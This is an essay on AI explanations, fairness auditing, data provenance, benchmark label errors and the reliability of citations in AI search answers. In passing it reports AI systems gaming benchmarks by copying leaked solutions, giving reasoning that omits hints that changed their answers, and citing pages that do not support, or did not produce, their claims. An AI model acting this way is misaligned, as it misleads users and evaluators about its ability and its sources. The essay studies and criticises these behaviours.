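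According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, post-hoc explanation methods that can only query a model from outside cannot reliably certify its fairness. The survey also argues that explanations can be unfair even if the model's predictions are fair. For example, a bank's explanations might be faithful for salaried applicants but much less so for self-employed ones, who would then find it harder to spot a mistake.

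An auditor can look for direct bias without any explanation from the model. In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names were more likely to lead to an interview. An auditor can test a language model that ranks job or loan applications in the same way, by submitting each application twice with only the name changed and comparing the results over hundreds of pairs. Reading the model's written reasons would not replace this test, since models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. But changing the name leaves in place proxies such as a women's college or a gap in employment, so the auditor would have to vary those too.

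### Does it look fair?

How fair people think a system is can depend more on its explanations than on its decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations. Eight were right, and the other six all followed gender stereotypes: the AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

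One group saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job, such as "research", and another saw words associated with gender, such as "husband". On average, the first group rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 and the second rated it at 2.54. The highlights came from two different models, but both made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so the recommendations cannot explain the difference in ratings.

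In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI about 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and chance could explain these differences.

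Even so, the explanations changed how equal the errors were between men and women. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of male professors, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations based on gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while those based on job-related words widened it. The gap shrank because people made more mistakes about men and fewer about women. The study's design partly guaranteed this, because 12 of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype, and overriding more of them, even at random, would have made the errors more equal. Someone who checked only the gap would have wrongly concluded that the gendered explanations helped people correct the AI.

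A smaller experiment suggests that explanations can make a system look fairer even to people who have been told that it discriminates. In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed 25 students imaginary decisions about health insurance and medical treatment. Some came with a statement that the system was unfair, for example that men paid 30 euros more than women with similar profiles. These statements lowered trust. But when the students also saw how much each factor had contributed to the decision, they trusted the unfair system more and were more inclined to agree that it treated men and women fairly.

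The statistics are weaker than they look, because Angerschmid and colleagues analysed 450 ratings from 25 people as though the ratings were independent. More worryingly, they suggest that designers could adjust explanations and fairness statements to "maximise user trust and perception of fairness". A company that followed this advice could improve its ratings without treating anyone more fairly.

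Explanations can make a system seem less fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a research review by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), describes a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a system had distributed something unevenly, and raised it when they helped people see that it had served everyone equally well. Explanations ought to work this way, but the ones in this study compared results across people, which a list of factors behind one decision does not do.

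Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of a system that recommends where police should patrol. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience chose between possible crime hotspots in eight rounds. In each round, they could change their choice after seeing the AI's, which was right half the time. Some received explanations as text, pictures or both. None of these made people better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust, but each version had only about three officers. Twelve of the other participants said they had simply followed the AI when an explanation was hard to understand.

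The title quotes a participant, but the experiment did not measure bias. The researchers decided which hotspots counted as correct, since nobody can establish this in real life, and they set aside the effects on residents. They cite other work for evidence of bias. Ensign and colleagues described how such systems can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate, because officers record more crime where they patrol and those records are used to make the next prediction. An explanation that gave "historical crime data" as the main factor would be faithful and probably sound sensible to most readers.

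### What is one applicant owed?

One objection to group measures is that they don't show whether an individual was treated properly. Suppose the bank adjusts its model until it wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants in each group, and the woman with the loan letter is one of those refused. She gains nothing from knowing that the bank wrongly refused the same share of good applicants in the other group. The bank could have equalised those rates just by treating the other group worse, and it could even equalise all its approval rates by lottery.

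A rival idea, individual fairness, is that similar people should get similar predictions. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in a comment article for *Nature*, point out that "similar" is hard to define. One in five people from sexual or gender minorities report discrimination in hiring, promotion and pay, so two equally able people may have different salaries on file. A bank that compared only their files could treat them differently and still meet this definition of fairness. Equal error rates have the same weakness. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people will be able to repay a loan, and a model can predict repayment correctly for every group while still reflecting that discrimination.

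The best reply to the objection is that group statistics are evidence about the process the woman went through, even though they do not entitle her to a loan. Everyone who was refused got three plausible reasons, so she could not tell from her own letter that good applicants like her are refused four times as often as others. Once somebody has made the comparison, she has grounds to demand that the bank justify the difference or look for a model with a smaller one. She still needs the real reasons for her own refusal and someone to complain to.

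The groups can also be too broad. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) found that when models infer people's occupations from their biographies, words such as "sister" and "romance" still influence the results in ways that standard corrections for group fairness ignore. A model could therefore treat women and men equally well on average while penalising women whose biographies sound more stereotypically feminine.

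Kusner and Loftus instead favour testing whether the same person would have received the same prediction if she had belonged to another group. Changing "woman" to "man" in her file is not enough, because as a man she might also have had a different job, salary and credit history. Estimating those differences requires a model of what causes what, and Kusner and Loftus warn that a bad one can make discrimination worse.

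## What do data quality and data provenance add?

Accuracy scores and fairness checks compare a model's outputs with recorded outcomes, so they can be no better than the records. The model may also have learned from records with the same mistakes, and an explanation usually won't reveal them. "You missed a payment last year" can faithfully explain why the model refused the woman a loan, even if she paid on time and her lender recorded it wrongly.

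Faults in data can affect outputs in several ways.

- Wrong labels. A label is the answer recorded for a case, such as "defaulted". If the bank's payment system marks some repaid loans as defaults, the model learns to refuse people who resemble those borrowers.
- Missing groups. A model has little basis for judging people who are rare in its data. The Royal Society mentions image recognition systems that failed for people from minority ethnic groups, and city sensors that may cover only certain kinds of neighbourhood.
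- Outdated records. A model trained on borrowers from a period of low interest rates has learned what people could afford then.
- Leaked test cases. If the training data include cases from the test, the model can score well by reproducing answers it has already seen.
- Shortcuts. A feature may happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, like the snow behind the wolves, and the model may rely on it.

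Leaks and shortcuts are especially hard to notice because they raise a model's test score.

### Mistakes in the answer key

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The rate ranges from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. A program flagged likely mistakes by comparing the labels with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged case, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged mistakes.

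In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000, or about 6%. Experts also found problems with 16% of the photographs they examined that the program had not picked out, which suggests the true figure is closer to 20%. However, in more than half of these extra cases, two labels fitted the photograph equally well.

Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 image models ranked on ImageNet as a whole, but it changed the ranking a lot on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raises their scores when the test contains the same mistakes.

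These 1,428 photographs made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall ranking. When the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs until the 1,428 made up 9% of the test, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The reversal on the 1,428 photographs may be exaggerated, though, because the program used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect labels, which gave an advantage to ResNet-50 and perhaps to similar models such as ResNet-18.

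A bank could choose the wrong model for the same reason. Suppose it tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers. Its payment system has wrongly recorded 60 of them as defaulters because their payments arrived over a public holiday. Model A has learned this pattern from earlier records, and Model B mostly has not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 940 borrowers with correct labels | 846 | 846 |
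| Repeats the wrong label for the other 60 | 48 | 6 |
| Accuracy according to the records | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Actual accuracy | 85.8% | 90.0% |

The bank would choose Model A, although Model B is better.

Labelling mistakes also spread between benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how benchmark labels stay fixed after release, and how developers copy the mistakes when they build new benchmarks from old ones.

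A test with wrong labels can penalise a model for choosing the better answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines a test set of human judgments about which of two AI answers is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, confirmed 191 of the labels as wrong. But at least two of three language models agreed on only 118 of these errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Some of the 191 may therefore be disagreements between people and language models about what makes a good answer.

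In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as wrong answers or instructions that omitted something the marking required. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for AI safety. These figures may be too high, because on three benchmarks whose faults other people had listed, only 41% to 58% of the system's findings closely matched the lists. The system was probably right more often than that, since the lists may have missed some real faults.

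### When the answers leak

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark with both leaks and faulty marking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, whose code and fixes many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task.

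Engineers also reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen problems that one of its earlier models often failed, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 problems were faulty.

Leaks and faulty marking make each other worse. Code could pass one problem only if it used a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly require. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A better programmer who had never seen the project might have failed. The written reasoning helped OpenAI notice the leak.

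OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because its coding system with GPT-5.5 had scored lower on SWE-Bench Pro (31 points) than on other tests (between 64 and 84), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

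But the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. After the firm substituted another test, OpenAI's system rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Replacing a faulty test can change a ranking that buyers use, although the new test may also measure somewhat different skills.

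### X-ray models that learned the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that could detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that this accuracy was due to how the data had been assembled. Many developers had used one source for X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and another for X-rays of other patients. As with the photographs of criminals, any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

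DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data put together in the same way. The COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the other images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single US hospital. They tested the networks on new images from these sources and on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the others.

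DeGrave and colleagues measured how often a network scores a random COVID-19 image higher than a random image without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5. Performance fell from 0.992 on familiar sources to 0.76 at new hospitals in one test, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks therefore lost 47% of their advantage over guessing in the first test and 60% in the second.

The drop revealed a problem, and explanation methods helped identify it. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 to resemble those of patients with it, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also frequently added or removed the letters.

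Finally, the researchers swapped the letters between two X-rays. This raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the letters did influence the output.

Testing at a new hospital might not have revealed every shortcut. The networks also used the patient's position, which differed between people with and without COVID-19 in both sets of data. Some of the performance they kept at the new hospitals may therefore have had nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models.

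Their study is good evidence that explanations help people who audit a model, even though heatmaps did little to help the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where he worked, that such a system might seem to work well on a few X-rays, but that the problems become clear only across many.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers found changing a network's design made little difference, while changing the data made a large one. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays of people with and without COVID-19.

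A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched four datasets for shortcuts based on an image's sharpness or contrast. It found them in the one that computer scientists had assembled, but in none of the three that medical professionals had assembled. One of those three was BIMCV, the Spanish collection from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken COVID-19 images. They had combined these with images from a separate collection, so a dataset can have problems even when one of its sources is sound.

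### A provenance record for the loan data

Anyone who knew that all the COVID-19 images came from one place and all the others from another could have suspected the fault before training a model. This kind of information is called provenance. It covers where data came from, how they were collected, what consent and licence apply to their use, and what has changed since. A short provenance record for the bank's training data might look like this.

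| Entry | What the bank recorded | Doubt it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The bank's own loan accounts; missed payments reported by a credit bureau | Who reported the woman's missed payment? |
| Collection | 40,000 people who received loans between 2019 and 2023 | Did the model learn anything about people the bank refused? |
| Labels | The payment system marks a loan as "defaulted" after 90 days without payment | What does the model predict, and who decided the answers? |
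| Consent | Customers agreed to the use of their accounts in credit decisions | Did people know about this use of their data? |
| Licence | The bureau's data may be used for lending but not for marketing | Is the bank allowed to use the data for this model? |
| Changes | In 2024, an analyst deleted 1,500 people with incomplete address histories | Did the cleaning remove a group, such as recent immigrants? |
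| Last update | December 2023 | Are the records too old for this year's applicants? |

A provenance record lets people check the data's quality. An auditor who knows that the default labels came from the payment system can compare 200 recorded defaults with the borrowers' bank statements. If 12 are wrong, she can estimate that about 6% of the recorded defaults are mistakes and look for a pattern in the errors. If the credit bureau later admits that it mixed up two customers, the bank can also use the record to find out which models were trained on the mistake and which applicants it affected.

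But a record doesn't make the data good. The bank could document perfectly that it trained its model only on people it had approved, and the model would have learned nothing about the people the bank refused. The record may also be false or incomplete. Excellent data may lose their record when somebody copies them. Their quality doesn't change, but an outsider has less reason to believe in it.

### Datasheets and machine-readable records

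Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Gebru and colleagues, are documents that people write to accompany data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises them as covering why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, what it is for, and how it is distributed and maintained. A good datasheet can include warnings that no program would generate, such as that the analyst deleted incomplete address histories in a hurry. But datasheets take effort to write, and a developer who combines hundreds of datasets has to condense hundreds of datasheets, if they exist, into something readable.

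Software can keep a more formal record. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard for such records. A PROV record links entities (such as a file), activities (such as deleting duplicates) and agents (such as the analyst responsible). The links specify which activity used or produced which file and who was responsible, so a program can trace an output back to its origins. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, a tool that extracts such histories from software that developers already use to manage their experiments.

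Records of this kind can also be used to generate explanations. A team at King's College London worked with the University of Southampton and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on a trial system that explains automated decisions from their provenance. For the loan, such a system could follow the links from the refusal back to the application, the missed payment and the credit bureau, then fill in a sentence such as "The model used a missed payment that the bureau reported on 12 January."

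This gives the woman the name of the organisation that can correct the mistake, which a list of factors does not. But it doesn't show how much the missed payment mattered. The model may have given the payment record almost no weight, so she would also need a faithful explanation of the model, or a test of what happens when the bank removes the payment from her file.

### Missing licences and undisclosed training data

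Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts, traced 1,858 text datasets to see how well developers document data. The datasets came from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the further training that makes a language model more helpful or suits it to a task. On popular sharing sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence. The researchers reduced this to 30% by searching the original papers and code, so in many cases the information existed but was missing from the sharing sites.

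Some of the licences that sites did display were wrong. When the researchers checked licences on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A developer who relied on the site could therefore break an author's conditions without knowing it. These figures are from 2023 and cover fine-tuning data, and a wrong licence does not mean that the text is inaccurate. But they show that provenance records can be unreliable, especially after several people have repackaged the data.

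Developers of large models disclose even less about pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) assessed the public documents of 41 releases from 17 language model families against 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness.

| | Models with public weights only | Models with training data and code largely public too |
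|---|---|---|
| Releases | 27 | 14 |
| Average score out of 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Range | 1 to 10 | 14 to 18 |

Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only three met the criterion for subject areas and only two met the criterion for languages. None adequately reported the overlap between its training data and the tests used to evaluate it, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or test answers in the training data.

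Disclosure is not improving steadily either. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and each one's share of the training text, but later Llama reports had no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases.

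A release got no credit for partial information, so a developer may have checked for overlap but published too little about it to get credit. A language model made the first assessment, although both researchers checked every result. The study excludes models whose weights are secret, and their developers may well disclose less. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, reports that major developers keep the origins of their training data secret for economic and proprietary reasons.

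### Can developers document data on this scale?

Developers have a point when they call complete documentation impossible, because nobody can write a datasheet entry for every page in a collection of web text. They can still document which collections they used, when they copied them, and what rules they applied to select and clean the text. Islam and Zaman found that all 14 of the more open releases met every criterion for how developers processed their data and provided enough for outsiders to obtain or reconstruct the data, so size alone does not explain why the others disclose so little.

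The selection rules are particularly important. A reader who knows only that a developer used Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, cannot tell which pages the developer kept. Islam and Zaman cite an audit of one widely used selection from the web, which found that the filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Even the more open developers struggled with some of the documentation, and none of the 14 met the criterion for languages.

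### Privacy and trade secrets

Publishing the bank's training data would expose its customers' finances, and the Royal Society warned that transparency can reveal sensitive information about individuals. This is a strong reason to withhold the data but a much weaker reason to withhold the provenance record, since the bank could publish every entry in the table above without naming a customer. Keeping the data secret also does not fully protect privacy, because researchers have recovered personal information from language models' training data just by studying what the models write.

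Trade secrets are a harder problem because a developer's advantage may come from its choice of sources. But secrecy can also protect a developer from copyright claims, and an outsider can't tell which reason a developer has for it. Mahari and colleagues name growing scrutiny of copyright as one reason developers avoid acknowledging their sources.

A developer could show confidential records to an independent auditor instead of the public. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes another option, which is to use cryptographic methods that can certify statistical properties of training data without revealing the data. For example, a bank might prove that at least 10% of the borrowers in its data were self-employed. The proof would not show that those borrowers were labeled correctly, and someone would first have to think to ask about self-employed people.

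### Do mistakes in the data matter if the model works?

Some researchers argue that modern models cope well with wrong labels, and for random mistakes in training data there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a share p of some group of borrowers default, and the payment system reverses a share e of all labels at random. The share of the group recorded as defaulters is then

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

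If 10% of labels are reversed, a group with a true default rate of 5% has a recorded rate of 14%, and a group with a true rate of 40% has a recorded rate of 42%. A model trained on these records can still learn that the second group is riskier. But it will greatly overestimate the probability that borrowers in the first group will default.

Mistakes that affect one group more than another are worse. If the system reverses labels only for self-employed people, perhaps because they pay on irregular dates, their recorded default rate will be 14% when their true rate is 5%. Salaried people with the same true rate will still have a recorded rate of 5%, so the model will learn that self-employed people are nearly three times as risky. Northcutt and colleagues found that the mistakes in their test sets were mostly systematic, not random.

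Developers also need correctly labeled test data to show that a model works well despite messy data. Northcutt and colleagues therefore advise developers with limited budgets to prioritize the quality of test labels over that of training labels. If the bank can afford to check only 1,000 records by hand, it should check the 1,000 it uses to test its models.

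## Does showing sources make an AI answer more trustworthy?

A provenance record covers all the data behind a model, while chatbots that search the web can put a link beside a single statement. Suppose the woman whose loan the bank refused asks a chatbot how long a missed payment stays on her credit record, and it answers "six years" with a link to a page. The link points to evidence that the answer is true. It doesn't explain why the chatbot gave that answer, whereas the three factors in the bank's letter were supposed to explain why the model refused her.

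The evidence is good only if the page exists, gives the period as six years and comes from someone who knows the rules. The link could instead lead to an error message, a page about missed payments that mentions no period, or the blog of a company that sells credit repair.

### How an answer gets its citations

In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system finds documents and then uses them to write an answer, and every step can go wrong. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this process in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

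1. The model decides whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search relies on its training, which may be out of date.
2. The model writes one or more queries. If it leaves out the woman's country, it may get another country's credit rules.
3. A search engine returns pages. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but were absent from Claude's.
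4. The model writes an answer from these pages and from its training. It can misread a page, or add something that none of the pages contains.
5. The model attaches citations. It can choose the wrong page or leave a statement without one.

Searching raised the accuracy ratings of three of the four models. The ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most, fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29 out of 5. An automated judge gave these ratings, and about a quarter to a third of them differed from human ratings by more than one point, so small differences are unreliable.

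Research tools that write long reports can fail at more points, because one AI agent often searches and passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) sorts the resulting errors into types. A sentence in the report may go beyond the notes, the notes may support the sentence but lack a citation, or the notes may have a citation that is missing from the report.

### Sources the model used and sources it added

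A model may cite a page that it didn't take the statement from, though most readers will assume it did. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss traced what happens inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Some systems are designed to write the text first and add citations afterwards.

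This may not matter if the woman only wants to know whether "six years" is right. A page from the credit bureau that gives six years supports the answer even if the model got the figure from its training. But a system that searches for sources after writing an answer is likely to find pages that support it, and the web has pages supporting almost any claim. The citation also doesn't show what would have changed the answer, so it can be as unfaithful an account of the model's behaviour as written reasoning that leaves out a hint.

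Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the system, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The cited pages also came from more popular websites than the retrieved pages did as a whole, so a list of citations can make an answer's sources look more reputable than they were.

At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page. For ChatGPT, the judge rated the accuracy of these claims at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. A citation that supports its claim is therefore a sign of accuracy, though the difference is modest.

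### How often do the sources support the answer?

Chatbots that search now rarely invent links. Amani and colleagues put invented links at 1% to 2% of citations. More often, a chatbot cites a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the statement.

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web (*Cited but Not Verified*). Software checked whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the same subject as the statement and whether it supported the statement's facts. The table covers eight of the models.

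| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Readers who only glance at a cited page will miss many bad citations. All of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% led to a relevant page, but nearly half of the citations were to relevant pages that didn't support the statement.

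More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements with support fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so readers would see a longer, apparently more thorough report with no obvious sign of the decline.

The scoring was strict. It counted a statement as unsupported if the judge was unsure, and it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The paper mentions 130 research questions, but the models' success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark that produced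 much higher figures, 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The ranking of models and the effect of more searching are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

The results also depend on whether a study counts statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough to put an answer in that group. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of lacking support, only 35% of ten-statement answers would be fully supported (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

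Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) examined 3,474 of these summaries on medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited text supported only about half of the 12,175 statements it could score, and 46.4% of those answering high-risk questions. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Overall, roughly a third of the factual statements came with a citation that supported them. The rest may be true, but a patient could not confirm them from the sources provided.

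A source can support a statement and still be a poor authority. *What Drives AI Citations?* (October 2026) collected AI answers to brand-related questions. ChatGPT took 64% of its citations from the brands' own websites. Gemini took 83% from third parties, but Reddit alone supplied 13%. If the woman asks whether her bank treats applicants fairly, the bank's own page on fairness may support every word of the answer, but she would learn very little from it about how the bank treats applicants.

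### Do people trust citations they haven't opened?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, conducted with 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted each answer. Some saw answers with clickable references, and others saw the same answers without them.

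References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a very small but statistically significant effect. A general description of how Google's AI search works had no detectable effect on average.

The researchers also replaced a good reference with a bad one in some answers. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be chance. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. The figures mostly support this, since the loss is at most about 0.05 points within the margin of error, roughly half of what references had added. But each altered answer contained only one bad reference among good ones. In five of the seven answers that the researchers could alter, the bad link was broken, and in the other two it opened an irrelevant page. For irrelevant pages, the margin of error is wider than the whole benefit of having references, so the experiment doesn't show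 whether they would cancel it. In an earlier experiment, random citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers, which is consistent with Li and Aral's conclusion.

People can't react to a bad source if they never open it. *Show me the evidence* cites one experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and another, on health questions, in which they did so about 7% of the time.

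Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log the pages people visited instead of asking them. In their experiment, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants could also use any other source. Ordinary web pages were opened for all six questions by 82 participants, while 63 opened none.

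The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages, and people were more likely to open them when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. In comments, 115 participants wrote that they checked only under certain conditions, but judging from the log, most people seem to have had a fixed habit.

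Very few people used the chatbot's citations. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from its links, perhaps because the researchers had put a web search button below the chatbot. A new search may be better than following the citations, since it can turn up pages that disagree with the answer.

But opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. One asked which country has the most forest per head, and many pages give the answer as French Guiana, which is a territory of France, not a country. Someone who stopped at the first page that matched the chatbot's answer could easily confirm a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence about simpler questions, where most pages are right.

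People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from the consulting itself.

### When the evidence is in the same window

*Show me the evidence* tested a design that makes checking easier. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, without leaving the page. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was right about half of the claims.

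Everyone could open the documents, but each group read a different written explanation. One group read reasons for the verdict, and a second read reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. The third read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage, like the groups given empty explanations in earlier experiments.

| Written explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
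|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for certainty or doubt | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Repetition of the verdict | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. In each of the three groups, the acceptance rate was 36 to 40 percentage points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and declined 64% of the wrong ones, so they chose appropriately in about 69% of cases, compared with 50% if they had accepted every verdict. Declining was easy, though, because participants only had to ask for more research and did not have to say whether the claim was true.

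Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. People who had real explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

The paper claims that accessible evidence has powerful effects on decisions, but the experiment can't show this because no group went without evidence. Participants might have done equally well with only the AI's percentages and their own knowledge. The task also favoured reading the evidence, because the claims came with just two documents, the instructions described all the evidence as reasonably reliable, and people knew their job was to assess claims. A doctoral thesis from July 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiment as its last chapter, so it isn't a second test.

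Participants complained that the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some looked for other signs of quality and treated documents with statistics as more credible. Numbers in an anonymous document don't prove that its author was careful, so even people who read the evidence may judge it by its appearance.

### What makes a check likely?

Like an unread explanation, an unread citation can raise trust without justifying it. But the woman can test a citation herself by opening the web page, whereas she would need access to the bank's model to test its three factors. A reader who finds a fault in a citation can also show it to others. Citations therefore come closer to Fok and Weld's standard, that an explanation should help a person verify the answer. They help less when the link leads to a sixty-page regulation, or to a medical paper that only a specialist can assess.

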